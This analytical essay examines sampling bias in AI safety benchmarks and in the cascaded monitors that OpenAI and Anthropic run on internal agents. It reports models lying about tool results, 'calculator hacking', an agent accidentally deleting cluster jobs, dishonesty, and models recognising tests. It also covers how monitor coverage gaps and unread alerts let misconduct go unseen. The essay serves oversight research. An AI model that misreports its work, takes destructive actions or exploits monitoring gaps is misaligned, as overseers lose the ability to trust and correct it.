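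A team can also distort a test set by removing items whose labels are in dispute. Suppose a filter correctly classifies 95% of a set's 900 clear items and 60% of its 100 borderline ones, for an overall accuracy of 91.5%. If the team drops 80 of the borderline items because the judges who label the set disagree about them, the same filter's accuracy rises to about 94%.

Choi and colleagues applied a strict version of this rule to ExpGuardMix, the dataset they used to train and test ExpGuard, their guard model for finance, medicine and law. Three language models from different developers labeled each example as "unharmful" or as one of 13 categories of harm, and an example stayed only if at least two labels matched. The rule discards an example that all three models label harmful if each assigns a different category, such as violence, harassment and hate speech. It removed 4.8% of the examples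 they had generated for the three professions. Choi and colleagues also removed examples whose final label contradicted what they had asked the generating model to write.

Such rules are reasonable because unreliable labels make a test's scores unreliable. The rules also have a limited effect on the overall score. A filter that classified 93% of the remaining examples correctly but only half of the discarded ones would be about 91% accurate on the full set. But the benchmark can no longer measure how a filter handles harm that fits several categories at once.

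ExpGuard's training data also contains about 8,900 real prompts, mostly from two public collections of chats. Choi and colleagues used labels from OpenAI's moderation filter to select a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts, although the same filter had an F1 of at most 1% on their professional prompts. Of the real prompts labelled harmful in the finished dataset, 66% involve sexual content, 18% hate speech and under 2% fraud. People may ask chatbots for sexual content far more often than for help with fraud, but a filter that can't recognise fraud would produce the same pattern.

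### Search pools and keyword datasets

Researchers who evaluate search engines face the same problem. They can't judge every document in a large collection, so they pool the top results of several search systems, have people judge those, and treat everything else as irrelevant. A later system gets no credit for relevant documents that none of the original systems ranked highly. Zobel examined the reliability of such tests in 1998, and Buckley and colleagues revisited the bias in 2007, when collections had grown much larger.

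Researchers usually built hate speech datasets by searching Twitter for terms strongly associated with hate and then labelling the results, according to *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020). The paper warns that these datasets may underrepresent many forms of hate speech. Wiegand and colleagues wrote about biased sampling in abusive-language datasets in 2019. A classifier that learns little more than the search terms can do well on a test set collected with the same terms.

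The way a benchmark's cases are selected can greatly affect how well detectors score on it. *HateDay* (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Publicly available detectors did far worse on these tweets than on standard academic datasets, especially in non-European languages.

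Keyword selection probably explains only part of the gap, because hate is also much rarer in a random sample. A detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a precision of 94% when half of the posts are hateful. Precision falls to 14% when 1% are hateful, even if the academic dataset had the right mix of types of hate. Comparing recall on the academic dataset and the random sample would separate the effects, because recall doesn't depend on prevalence.

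### Forecasting misbehaviour from ordinary conversations

The best test of failure-selected prompts against a uniform sample comes from an OpenAI study that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast how new models would behave. Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They drew user messages at random from conversations with the previous model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the new model's release, they ran the same checks on its real conversations to test the forecast.

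They compared this with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had previously caused models to misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and harassment, across three model releases. For each of the 27 combinations, each method predicted whether the misbehaviour would become more or less common.

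| Change in the real rate | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

Neither method did much better than chance on small changes. The uniform sample was clearly better on large ones, but the whole difference comes from five comparisons. Three of these concern extremism, where every model had a 0% failure rate on the Challenging Prompts, so the test could not predict any change. The other two concern help with violent crimes, which the Challenging Prompts wrongly predicted would become more common. Both methods made the same mistake about sexual content in GPT-5.2.

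Some of the correct forecasts about extremism may also have been lucky. They relied on simulated rates of around 1 per 100,000 replies, which would be two or three cases in a sample of 200,000. The researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes for only the nine GPT-5.4 comparisons, and the other 18 were retrospective.

Failure rates are much higher on the Challenging Prompts than in real use. GPT-5 produced hateful content in response to 11.7% of the relevant Challenging Prompts, but in only 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies, about a thousandth as often. The two rates can also change by very different amounts. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on prompts about sexual content involving minors fell from 8.7% to 0.9%, while the rate in real use fell only from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000. A developer presumably works hardest on the failures it already knows about, so a test made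 of known failures will tend to exaggerate its progress.

The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools, and compared the simulation with a forecast that reused the previous model's rates. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. A forecast of no change is hard to beat when rates change little, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will change little.

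One of the simulation's successes was forecasting how often the model would lie about tools, for example by inventing their results. The rate was 65 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

### The calculator-hacking miss

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 11.0, so the simulation forecast a fall when the rate rose.

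Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from the sample. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, using the same simulation software. Because the conversations were then the right ones, any remaining error had to come from those differences. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their software generated replies differently from the live system, and say they have since fixed this.

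A representative set of prompts is not enough if the model has different tools or settings in the test than in the original conversation. Reproducing those conditions is hardest for agents, whose next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed. In an experiment on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, another model imitated the tools' responses. A judge comparing real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

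Another weakness is that the same graders scored both the simulated and the real replies. If they overlook some kind of misbehaviour, both measured rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate in the error figures.

Ordinary conversations do have an advantage beyond their mix of topics, because models seldom recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each of six groups of conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users.

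### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People received free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting its creators publish their chats. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation on 100,000 of these conversations. Rates forecast from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often in 64% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

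In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecasts from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from very rare ones, but not to show whether a problem's rate has doubled. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although its conversations predate that model by more than a year.

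It did much worse on agent-related misbehaviour. For six categories, such as misstating what a tool returned or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The same post gives an average error of only 3.6-fold across all categories of misaligned behaviour, so the two figures presumably average the errors differently. WildChat contains little that resembles agents' work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

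A uniform sample is representative only of the collection it comes from. Sampling WildChat at random, for example, doesn't correct for the fact that its users chose to take part, knew that others would read their chats, and wrote them in 2023 and 2024, before any of the models under test came out.

### When an enriched set is the better test

Uniform samples are nearly useless for very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. An enriched set deliberately makes harmful or difficult cases more common than they are in real traffic. It can contain 200 harmful cases and 200 harmless look-alikes without anyone having to label millions of random conversations.

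For the most severe harms, a team may not need a rate. If a model will help build a biological weapon when asked in a particular way, the developer needs to know, even if no user has asked that way yet. Past conversations won't contain such a request, and they may not contain the situations that a new tool makes possible.

Enriched sets also make it easier to tell models apart. Suppose one chatbot misbehaves in 2 of every 100,000 conversations and another in 4. Even with a sample of 100,000 conversations from each, a difference of about two failures could easily be due to chance. If the same chatbots fail on 5% and 10% of 1,000 difficult prompts, the difference is clear, though only for prompts of that kind.

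Ordinary chats and tests designed to provoke misconduct sometimes rank models similarly. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four developers replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failings such as invented facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is not evidence that ordinary chats can predict rare and serious misconduct.

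One can combine the two approaches by oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and then weighting the results, as in the audits of discarded records. Williams and colleagues suggest this for rare failures but have not yet tried it. The method requires a known inclusion probability for every prompt, which collections of past failures don't have.

### Filtering what a model learns

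AI developers also use cascades to remove dangerous or offensive text from language models' training data. A false alarm then wastes a reviewer's time and also keeps acceptable text out of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filtering could keep a model from learning about biological weapons. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from research papers on hazardous biology, and treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspect. One version of the filter removed every suspect document, 8.4% of the main training collection. Another escalated the suspect documents to a small classifier and removed only those it scored above a threshold. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data.

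| Filter throughout training | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Random guessing gives 25% on both biology tests, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge when the answer options were hidden. The classifier returned some of the harmless documents to the training set without restoring much of the hazardous knowledge. Differences of a point or two between the filters may be noise, since the comparison appears to rest on one training run per filter.

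The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training did. But filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they did well on a test where each question came with a passage containing the answer.

These results are better evidence for the filter than its measured recall. O'Brien and colleagues report that the word list recognised 98.0% of hazardous documents in a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. They then added 1,027 hazardous web pages to make the test more varied, and recall rose to 98.2%. But they took those pages from documents the word list had already escalated, so it could not miss any. Adding 1,027 pages that were certain to be caught to the original 9,782 documents produces exactly this rise. Neither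 figure shows how often the list misses hazardous web pages that use other words.

Testing the trained model avoids that problem, because the model's answers don't depend on the filter's labels. But the filter and the test are still linked, because the papers that supplied the filter's word list include sources for some of the test questions. The filter may work less well on hazardous topics that neither the papers nor the questions cover.

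A word list also removes a lot of harmless science. This one includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", and two such terms are enough to exclude a document. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on tests of general ability, but such tests could easily miss a loss confined to one small subject.

### Whose text the filters remove

Filters for offensive text can remove mentions of some groups from training data more often than mentions of others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026) ran four such filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. One filter, a list of sexual vocabulary, flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those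 that mentioned men. All three guard models showed gaps in the same direction. A list of slurs, however, flagged fewer of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than the cisgender ones (5.7%).

The figures are this high because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. This selection can create differences between groups. Suppose the sexual word list flags 20 of every 1,000 sentences about men and 20 of every 1,000 about women, and the other filters flag another 20 about men and none about women. Among flagged sentences, the word list's share is then 50% for men and 100% for women, although it treats both groups alike. The gaps in the audit may well be real, but rates calculated over all sentences would be better evidence, and would also show what share of all text about each group the filters remove.

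The filters often disagreed. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged 0.4%. Which filter a developer chooses can therefore matter more than where they set its threshold.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. This doesn't mean that 88.5% of everything such filters remove is harmless, because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed, and the students agreed with each other only moderately. The students also had to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than just judge whether it contained sexual language.

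### Keeping a random sample beside the enriched one

The simplest remedy for a benchmark built from filtered cases is to add a random sample and report the two separately. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of memory rather than safety. It used 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion to test whether a chatbot can tell when something said earlier matters now. In a random sample of 1,169 user messages, only 40 (3.4%) needed context from outside the current thread. That was too few to study, so the benchmark also included an enriched group of 364 messages that needed such context.

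Every rate comes from the random sample, and the enriched group is used only to examine what systems do when a message needs an earlier one. Combining the two would have put the share of such messages at 26% (404 of 1,533), nearly eight times the real share. Combined scores can also hide failures. A method that looks at the five most recent messages finds a needed one 95.9% of the time across all items that need any earlier message, but only 2.2% of the time when the needed message is far back.

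The contents of the enriched group still depend on how the researchers selected them. A language model proposed messages that seemed to refer to something distant, and a second step checked each proposal. Because the second step could only reject proposals, the group lacks messages whose connection to the past the model overlooked. Behnam and colleagues therefore treat 3.4% as a minimum.

When harm is very rare, a random sample will probably contain no harmful cases, but it will still show how often a filter raises false alarms on ordinary traffic, which a set full of difficult cases can't. To include harmful cases, the company could add those that the filter missed and the audit of the discard set found, along with their inclusion probabilities so that users of the benchmark can weight them.

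### Using several filters and recording what each found

Collecting cases with several filters reduces the advantage of any one of them. In the example with filters A and B, the two together catch 960 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. On a test set of those 960, A and B each score 83%, while an equally good third filter whose misses are unrelated to theirs scores 80%. Using two filters instead of one to collect the cases shrinks the unfair gap from 20 percentage points to about three.

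Recording which filters found each case can remove the gap, because users can then score A only on the cases that B found and B only on the cases that A found. A catches 640 of the 800 cases that B found, and both filters score 80%, which is correct. As with capture-recapture estimates, these scores will be too high if the filters tend to miss the same cases, so dissimilar filters work best. User complaints can also supply cases found without any filter. The same precautions matter for training sets, particularly if a monitor will learn from its own alerts.

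Dataset builders can put cases on which the judges disagree in a separate file, with every judge's verdict. Researchers can then use the file to study how a filter treats borderline harm, or ignore it if they only want clean labels.

The rest is record-keeping. The company could publish a short table with its benchmark:

| Information | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Search frame | 10,000,000 ordinary chats, without temporary chats, attachments or business accounts |
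| First-stage filter | Version 3.2, with its exact instructions |
| Threshold | 0.31 |
| Escalated and discarded | 200,000 and 9,800,000 |
| Cases confirmed | 684 |
| Cases with disputed labels | 45, in a separate file |
| Audit of the discard set | 100,000 checked, 15 harmful, with inclusion probabilities |

Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers who use a word list to remove training data publish the list and how often it flags text about different groups. O'Brien and colleagues published the size of their word list, the two-term rule, the classifier's threshold and the share of documents removed. They note that several leading developers say they filter their training data, but that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

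A company may have good reasons to keep some of this private, since a published word list or threshold can help people evade a filter that is still in use. But the counts would help an attacker very little. For example, a company could report that its filter discarded 9.8 million of 10 million conversations, and that an audit of 100,000 discarded conversations found 15 harmful ones.

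## Running a monitor that learns from its own alerts

Unlike the bias in a published benchmark, which stays the same, a monitor's bias can grow over time. If the company repeats its search every month and retrains the first stage on the results, the cases one filter misses can cause the next filter to miss more of the same kind.

### Two rounds of retraining

Only escalated conversations get a label from a stronger model or a person. The other 9.8 million have none, and a team that needs harmless training examples can get them without more labeling by assuming the whole discard set is harmless. In the running example, this assumption is wrong for 200 conversations, 160 of them implicit.

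The error looks negligible, as it affects only 0.002% of the harmless labels. But harmful examples are so scarce that 200 wrong labels matter. Of the explicit cases in the training data, 760 have the label "harmful" and 40 "harmless". For implicit harm, the figures are 40 and 160. (This assumes that the later stages confirm every harmful conversation they receive. With the losses described earlier, only 19 of the 200 implicit cases would have the right label.)

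A classifier trained on these labels learns how often each kind of conversation is labeled harmful. If it can't distinguish the 40 implicit cases that the old filter caught from the 160 it missed, it will give all 200 about a fifth of the correct score. How many then fall below the threshold depends on how widely the scores vary. The table is based on three assumptions: the natural logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the threshold stays fixed, and 1,000 new harmful conversations with the same mix arrive each month.

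| | First filter | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cases caught, of 800 | 760 | 758 | 758 |
| Implicit cases caught, of 200 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| All cases caught, of 1,000 | 800 | 768 | 760 |
| Recall measured on the previous month's labels | | 90% | 93% |

After two rounds, the monthly count is only 5% lower than at the start, but the company finds two implicit cases a month instead of 40. Anyone who read the confirmed cases would conclude that implicit harm had almost disappeared. Measured recall rises between the two retrainings because the labels contain fewer of the cases that the new filter would miss.

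The speed of this decline depends on invented numbers. A filter that could tell the 40 from the 160 would copy the old one and go on finding 40 a month. A large model that already recognises implicit harm might also keep recognising it despite some wrong labels. But neither filter would learn from the cases it had missed.

The filter needs harmful examples that it didn't select itself, such as those from complaints, a different kind of filter or a random audit. Leaving the discard set out of the training data wouldn't work well, because the filter would then learn only from conversations that an earlier filter flagged, and might score ordinary ones badly. Dividing every score by the overall recall would raise them all by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

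### The review queue as another filter

People can't read every alert, so whatever selects the ones they read is another stage of the cascade. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, that produced about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model removed common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, one for every 500 flags. Anthropic had tested the monitor on simulated misconduct, but not the smaller model that filtered its flags.

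Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that by April, researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week. For one of the two monitors then running, the second stage removed 95% of the flags. Anthropic tested that stage by adding five transcripts of staged misconduct to a day's traffic, and the stage kept four. Because the test used only five transcripts, the stage's true recall could be as low as 34%. Anthropic also regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring the effect on recall.

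The pipeline also lost real incidents at this point. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage focuses on a list of high-risk scenarios, and says it would have liked to see both incidents.

Unread alerts are easily mistaken for ones that a reviewer dismissed. Suppose a company's reviewers have time for 300 alerts a month and read the highest-scoring ones. If the company's software closes the rest as "no action", the next filter will learn to treat them as harmless. The company can instead record unread alerts as unlabelled, and have reviewers read the 250 highest-scoring alerts and 50 drawn at random from the rest. The random sample would show what kinds of case are missed when alerts are chosen only by score.

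Reviewers can also be wrong about the alerts they read. Anthropic had a related problem with the tasks it uses to train its models. In spring 2026, staff were creating tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each task that the automated checks flagged. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. A monitor that learned from such dismissals would stop raising those correct flags. A second person could reread a random sample of dismissed alerts to estimate how often reviewers make this mistake.

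### Why the number of alerts can stay the same

A filter's recall can fall without retraining because users, models and topics change. If the mix of harm changes, recall can fall while the number of cases found stays the same. For example, if explicit harm drops from 800 cases a month to 750 while implicit harm rises from 200 to 440, the filter still finds about 800 cases a month, although total harm has risen by 19% and recall has fallen from 80% to 67%.

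Some counts are steady by design. If the company always escalates the highest-scoring 2% of conversations, it will escalate 200,000 out of 10 million whatever they contain. How many transcripts people read usually depends on staffing. Anthropic's figure was about 50 a week in April, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the same figure for August. That figure reflects how much time the researchers had, so it can't be used to measure how often the models misbehaved.

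A rise in alerts can be just as hard to interpret. Early in Mythos Preview's internal use, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 0.3% of the traffic it read. After Anthropic switched to a version that reasons before giving its verdict, the monitor flagged 1%. The new version was more sensitive on most of Anthropic's test sets, which probably explains much of the rise, but the two figures also come from different periods of use.

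### Measurements that reveal a change

The escalation rate is the easiest figure to track, and a sudden jump often means that something has broken. But it is almost useless for measuring harm, because 99.6% of the conversations that the company's first stage escalates are harmless. If every harmful conversation disappeared, the rate would fall only from 2% to 1.992%. A team that holds the escalation rate constant can track the score threshold for escalation instead, which will move when the traffic changes.

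The full distribution of scores can reveal changes such as a new cluster of conversations just below the threshold, which may come from a new product or a new way of phrasing requests. The company can check whether the traffic or the filter has changed by keeping a fixed archive of old conversations and scoring it with every new version. The archive's scores shift only if the filter has changed, so a shift in the live scores alone comes from the traffic. Neither measurement needs labels, so neither can show whether the records that moved are harmful.

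Known positives can show whether retraining has made the filter worse at catching implicit cases. Suppose the company runs both the old filter and the retrained one on the 20 implicit cases it learned about from complaints. The number caught would drop from about four to one, which could be chance. Their typical score would also fall to about a fifth of its old value, which is easier to notice. With 60 implicit cases, the number caught would fall from about 12 to three, which would be convincing on its own.

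The known positives used to test the filter have to be fresh. Once one has entered the training data, the filter may catch that particular conversation while missing others like it. Old cases are also a poor test of whether the filter catches new behaviour, such as the calculator hacking that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The company therefore needs a steady supply of new cases, and should set some aside for testing before using the rest for training.

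### What a permanent random audit costs

The other measurements either rely on cases that somebody has already noticed or use no labels. A permanent random audit of the discard set avoids both limitations, but it finds very little. Checking 0.1% of the discards means reading 9,800 conversations a month, which adds about 5% to the second stage's workload. Since 1 discard in 49,000 is harmful, the audit will find an average of 0.2 harmful conversations a month, and in about four months out of five it will find none.

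The company therefore has to pool its audits. Over a year it would read 117,600 discards and expect to find 2.4 harmful ones, each representing about 83 missed cases a month. If it found none all year, the upper limit would be about 250 missed cases a month, or a first-stage recall of at least 76% if it keeps catching 800. But if the company retrains its filter every month, the pooled figure averages twelve different filters and may not describe the current one.

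An audit of this size would not detect the decline in the retraining example. Missed cases rise from 200 a month to 240, so the number the audit is expected to find rises from 2.4 a year to 2.9. The types of cases it finds are more informative than the count. After the second retraining, 198 of the 240 missed cases are implicit, compared with two of the 760 that the filter catches. If the audit found even three cases, two or three of them would probably be implicit, a kind that the company had almost stopped seeing.

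Weighting the audit towards high-scoring discards helps it find more missed cases. In the earlier stratified example, 150 of the 200 missed cases were among the 490,000 discards nearest the threshold. If the company used half of its 9,800 readings there, it would find about 1.5 cases a month instead of 0.2. But retraining on wrong labels pushes missed cases further below the threshold, so this audit would find a smaller share of them as the problem got worse. That is a good reason to keep using the other half on the rest of the discards.

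### Two companies' monitors for their own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor the agents that their employees use, but have made different choices about what to read.

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic covered | Internal coding agents | Claude Code, for over 90% of employees | Most internal users |
| Share a monitor reads | 99.9% | At least 10% of code edits and commands | From 0.02% to all, depending on the type |
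| Alerts | About 1,000 of moderate severity in five months | About 10,000 a week | About 1% of the traffic read by one monitor |
| Human review | Moderate alerts go to safety and security staff | About 20 transcripts a week, plus summaries | About 50 transcripts a week |

OpenAI had its most capable model at the time read nearly all coding traffic, so almost none was lost to a cheap first-stage filter. Over five months the system read tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work), according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. The average of about 46 alerts a week is close to the number of transcripts Anthropic's researchers were reading each week in April. But OpenAI sent its moderate alerts for review, while Anthropic's researchers read a small selection from a much larger number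 of flags.

Anthropic's sampling costs less, and a team that knows the sampling rates can correct for what random sampling misses, but not for what an untested second stage discards. Anthropic's monitor also reads the earlier actions in a transcript, so checking 10% of commands covers more than 10% of the agents' actions.

The 99.9% figure applies only to coding agents. OpenAI said the remainder came mainly from bespoke or local setups, so it was not a random 0.1%. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, studied coverage as of 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports their estimate as roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. Both figures could be correct, because the estimate is for a later date and presumably a broader range of agents, but the difference shows how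 much a coverage figure depends on what the company counts.

OpenAI has since expanded the system. In September, it reported "universal monitoring of full trajectories" for GPT-6 Astra and similar models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which OpenAI published in October, describes a sequence of activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and finally human review. If the probes decide what the reviewing model reads, the system again has a discard set, and universal monitoring means only that a probe scores everything. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which is the right check for this problem.

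### How to read "none found"

None of OpenAI's real conversations in those five months triggered the highest severity level, which is meant for serious problems such as coherent scheming. To interpret such a result, one needs the number of records searched and the recall of the whole search. The rule of three assumes that a search catches every harmful record it reads. When it doesn't, the 95% upper bound is

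highest plausible rate = 3 / (records searched × recall)

Suppose a monitor reads 10 million records and finds nothing. With perfect recall, there could be up to three harmful records among them. With a recall of 10% there could be 30, and with 1%, 300. If nobody knows the recall, the result sets no upper bound. The Next Web described an extreme case in which classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, so their recall was zero.

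If OpenAI's "tens of millions" of trajectories means 20 million, perfect recall would put the rate of top-severity behaviour below 1 in 6.7 million. With 10% recall, the limit would be 1 in 670,000. It is hard to know which limit is closer to the truth, because a company that has never confirmed a real case of scheming can measure recall only on invented ones. If the monitor rates a case of scheming as moderate, the case will be among the 1,000 alerts, but the top-severity count will stay at zero unless a reviewer corrects the rating.

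Anthropic similarly said in February that neither its monitors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the disasters it was most worried about, such as a model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic had measured the recall of the first monitor but not of the model that filtered its flags. A cascade's recall is the product of its stages' recalls, so the overall recall was unknown, and so was the bound that depends on it. There is some evidence that the later pipeline's recall was well above zero. By April, the pipeline had alerted researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions by Mythos Preview, and to cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

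The bound also covers only the kind of traffic that the monitor reads. thezvi doubts Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, because Anthropic learned of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests only from a retrospective review. Casar likewise saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. This was mainly a coverage failure, because the standing monitor didn't read most evaluations. However good its recall was on coding agents, a lack of alerts there could not bound how much misbehavior occurred elsewhere.

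### Catching everything that employees reported

OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as incidents they had not reported. This is a real test because the reports are known positives, and failing it would indicate a serious problem with the monitor. How much passing it shows depends first on the number of reports. If there were five, recall could be as low as 55% even on the kind of incident that employees report.

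The larger problem is that employees report only what they notice, and more reports would not fix this. Suppose 1,000 agents misbehave. In 300 cases the result is conspicuous, such as a deleted folder, and in 700 it is quiet, such as a false statement about a test that nobody reruns. The monitor catches all the conspicuous cases and 40% of the quiet ones, so its true recall is 58%. If employees report 50 cases, all conspicuous, the monitor will have flagged every one. The usual calculation then gives a lower bound on recall of 94%, which is correct for conspicuous cases and far too high for quiet ones.

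The monitor found additional incidents, which shows that employees overlook a good deal. We can't tell from these incidents how much the monitor overlooks, because an incident that both the employees and the monitor missed would be on neither list.

A flagged incident may still not reach a person. Anthropic's monitor flagged both accidental job deletions, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. A company that says its monitor flagged the incidents its employees reported could also state how many reports there were, how many had already reached a person through the monitor, and whether the employees noticed the problem before they saw an alert. A report prompted by an alert can't reveal a miss, because the monitor had already flagged the incident.
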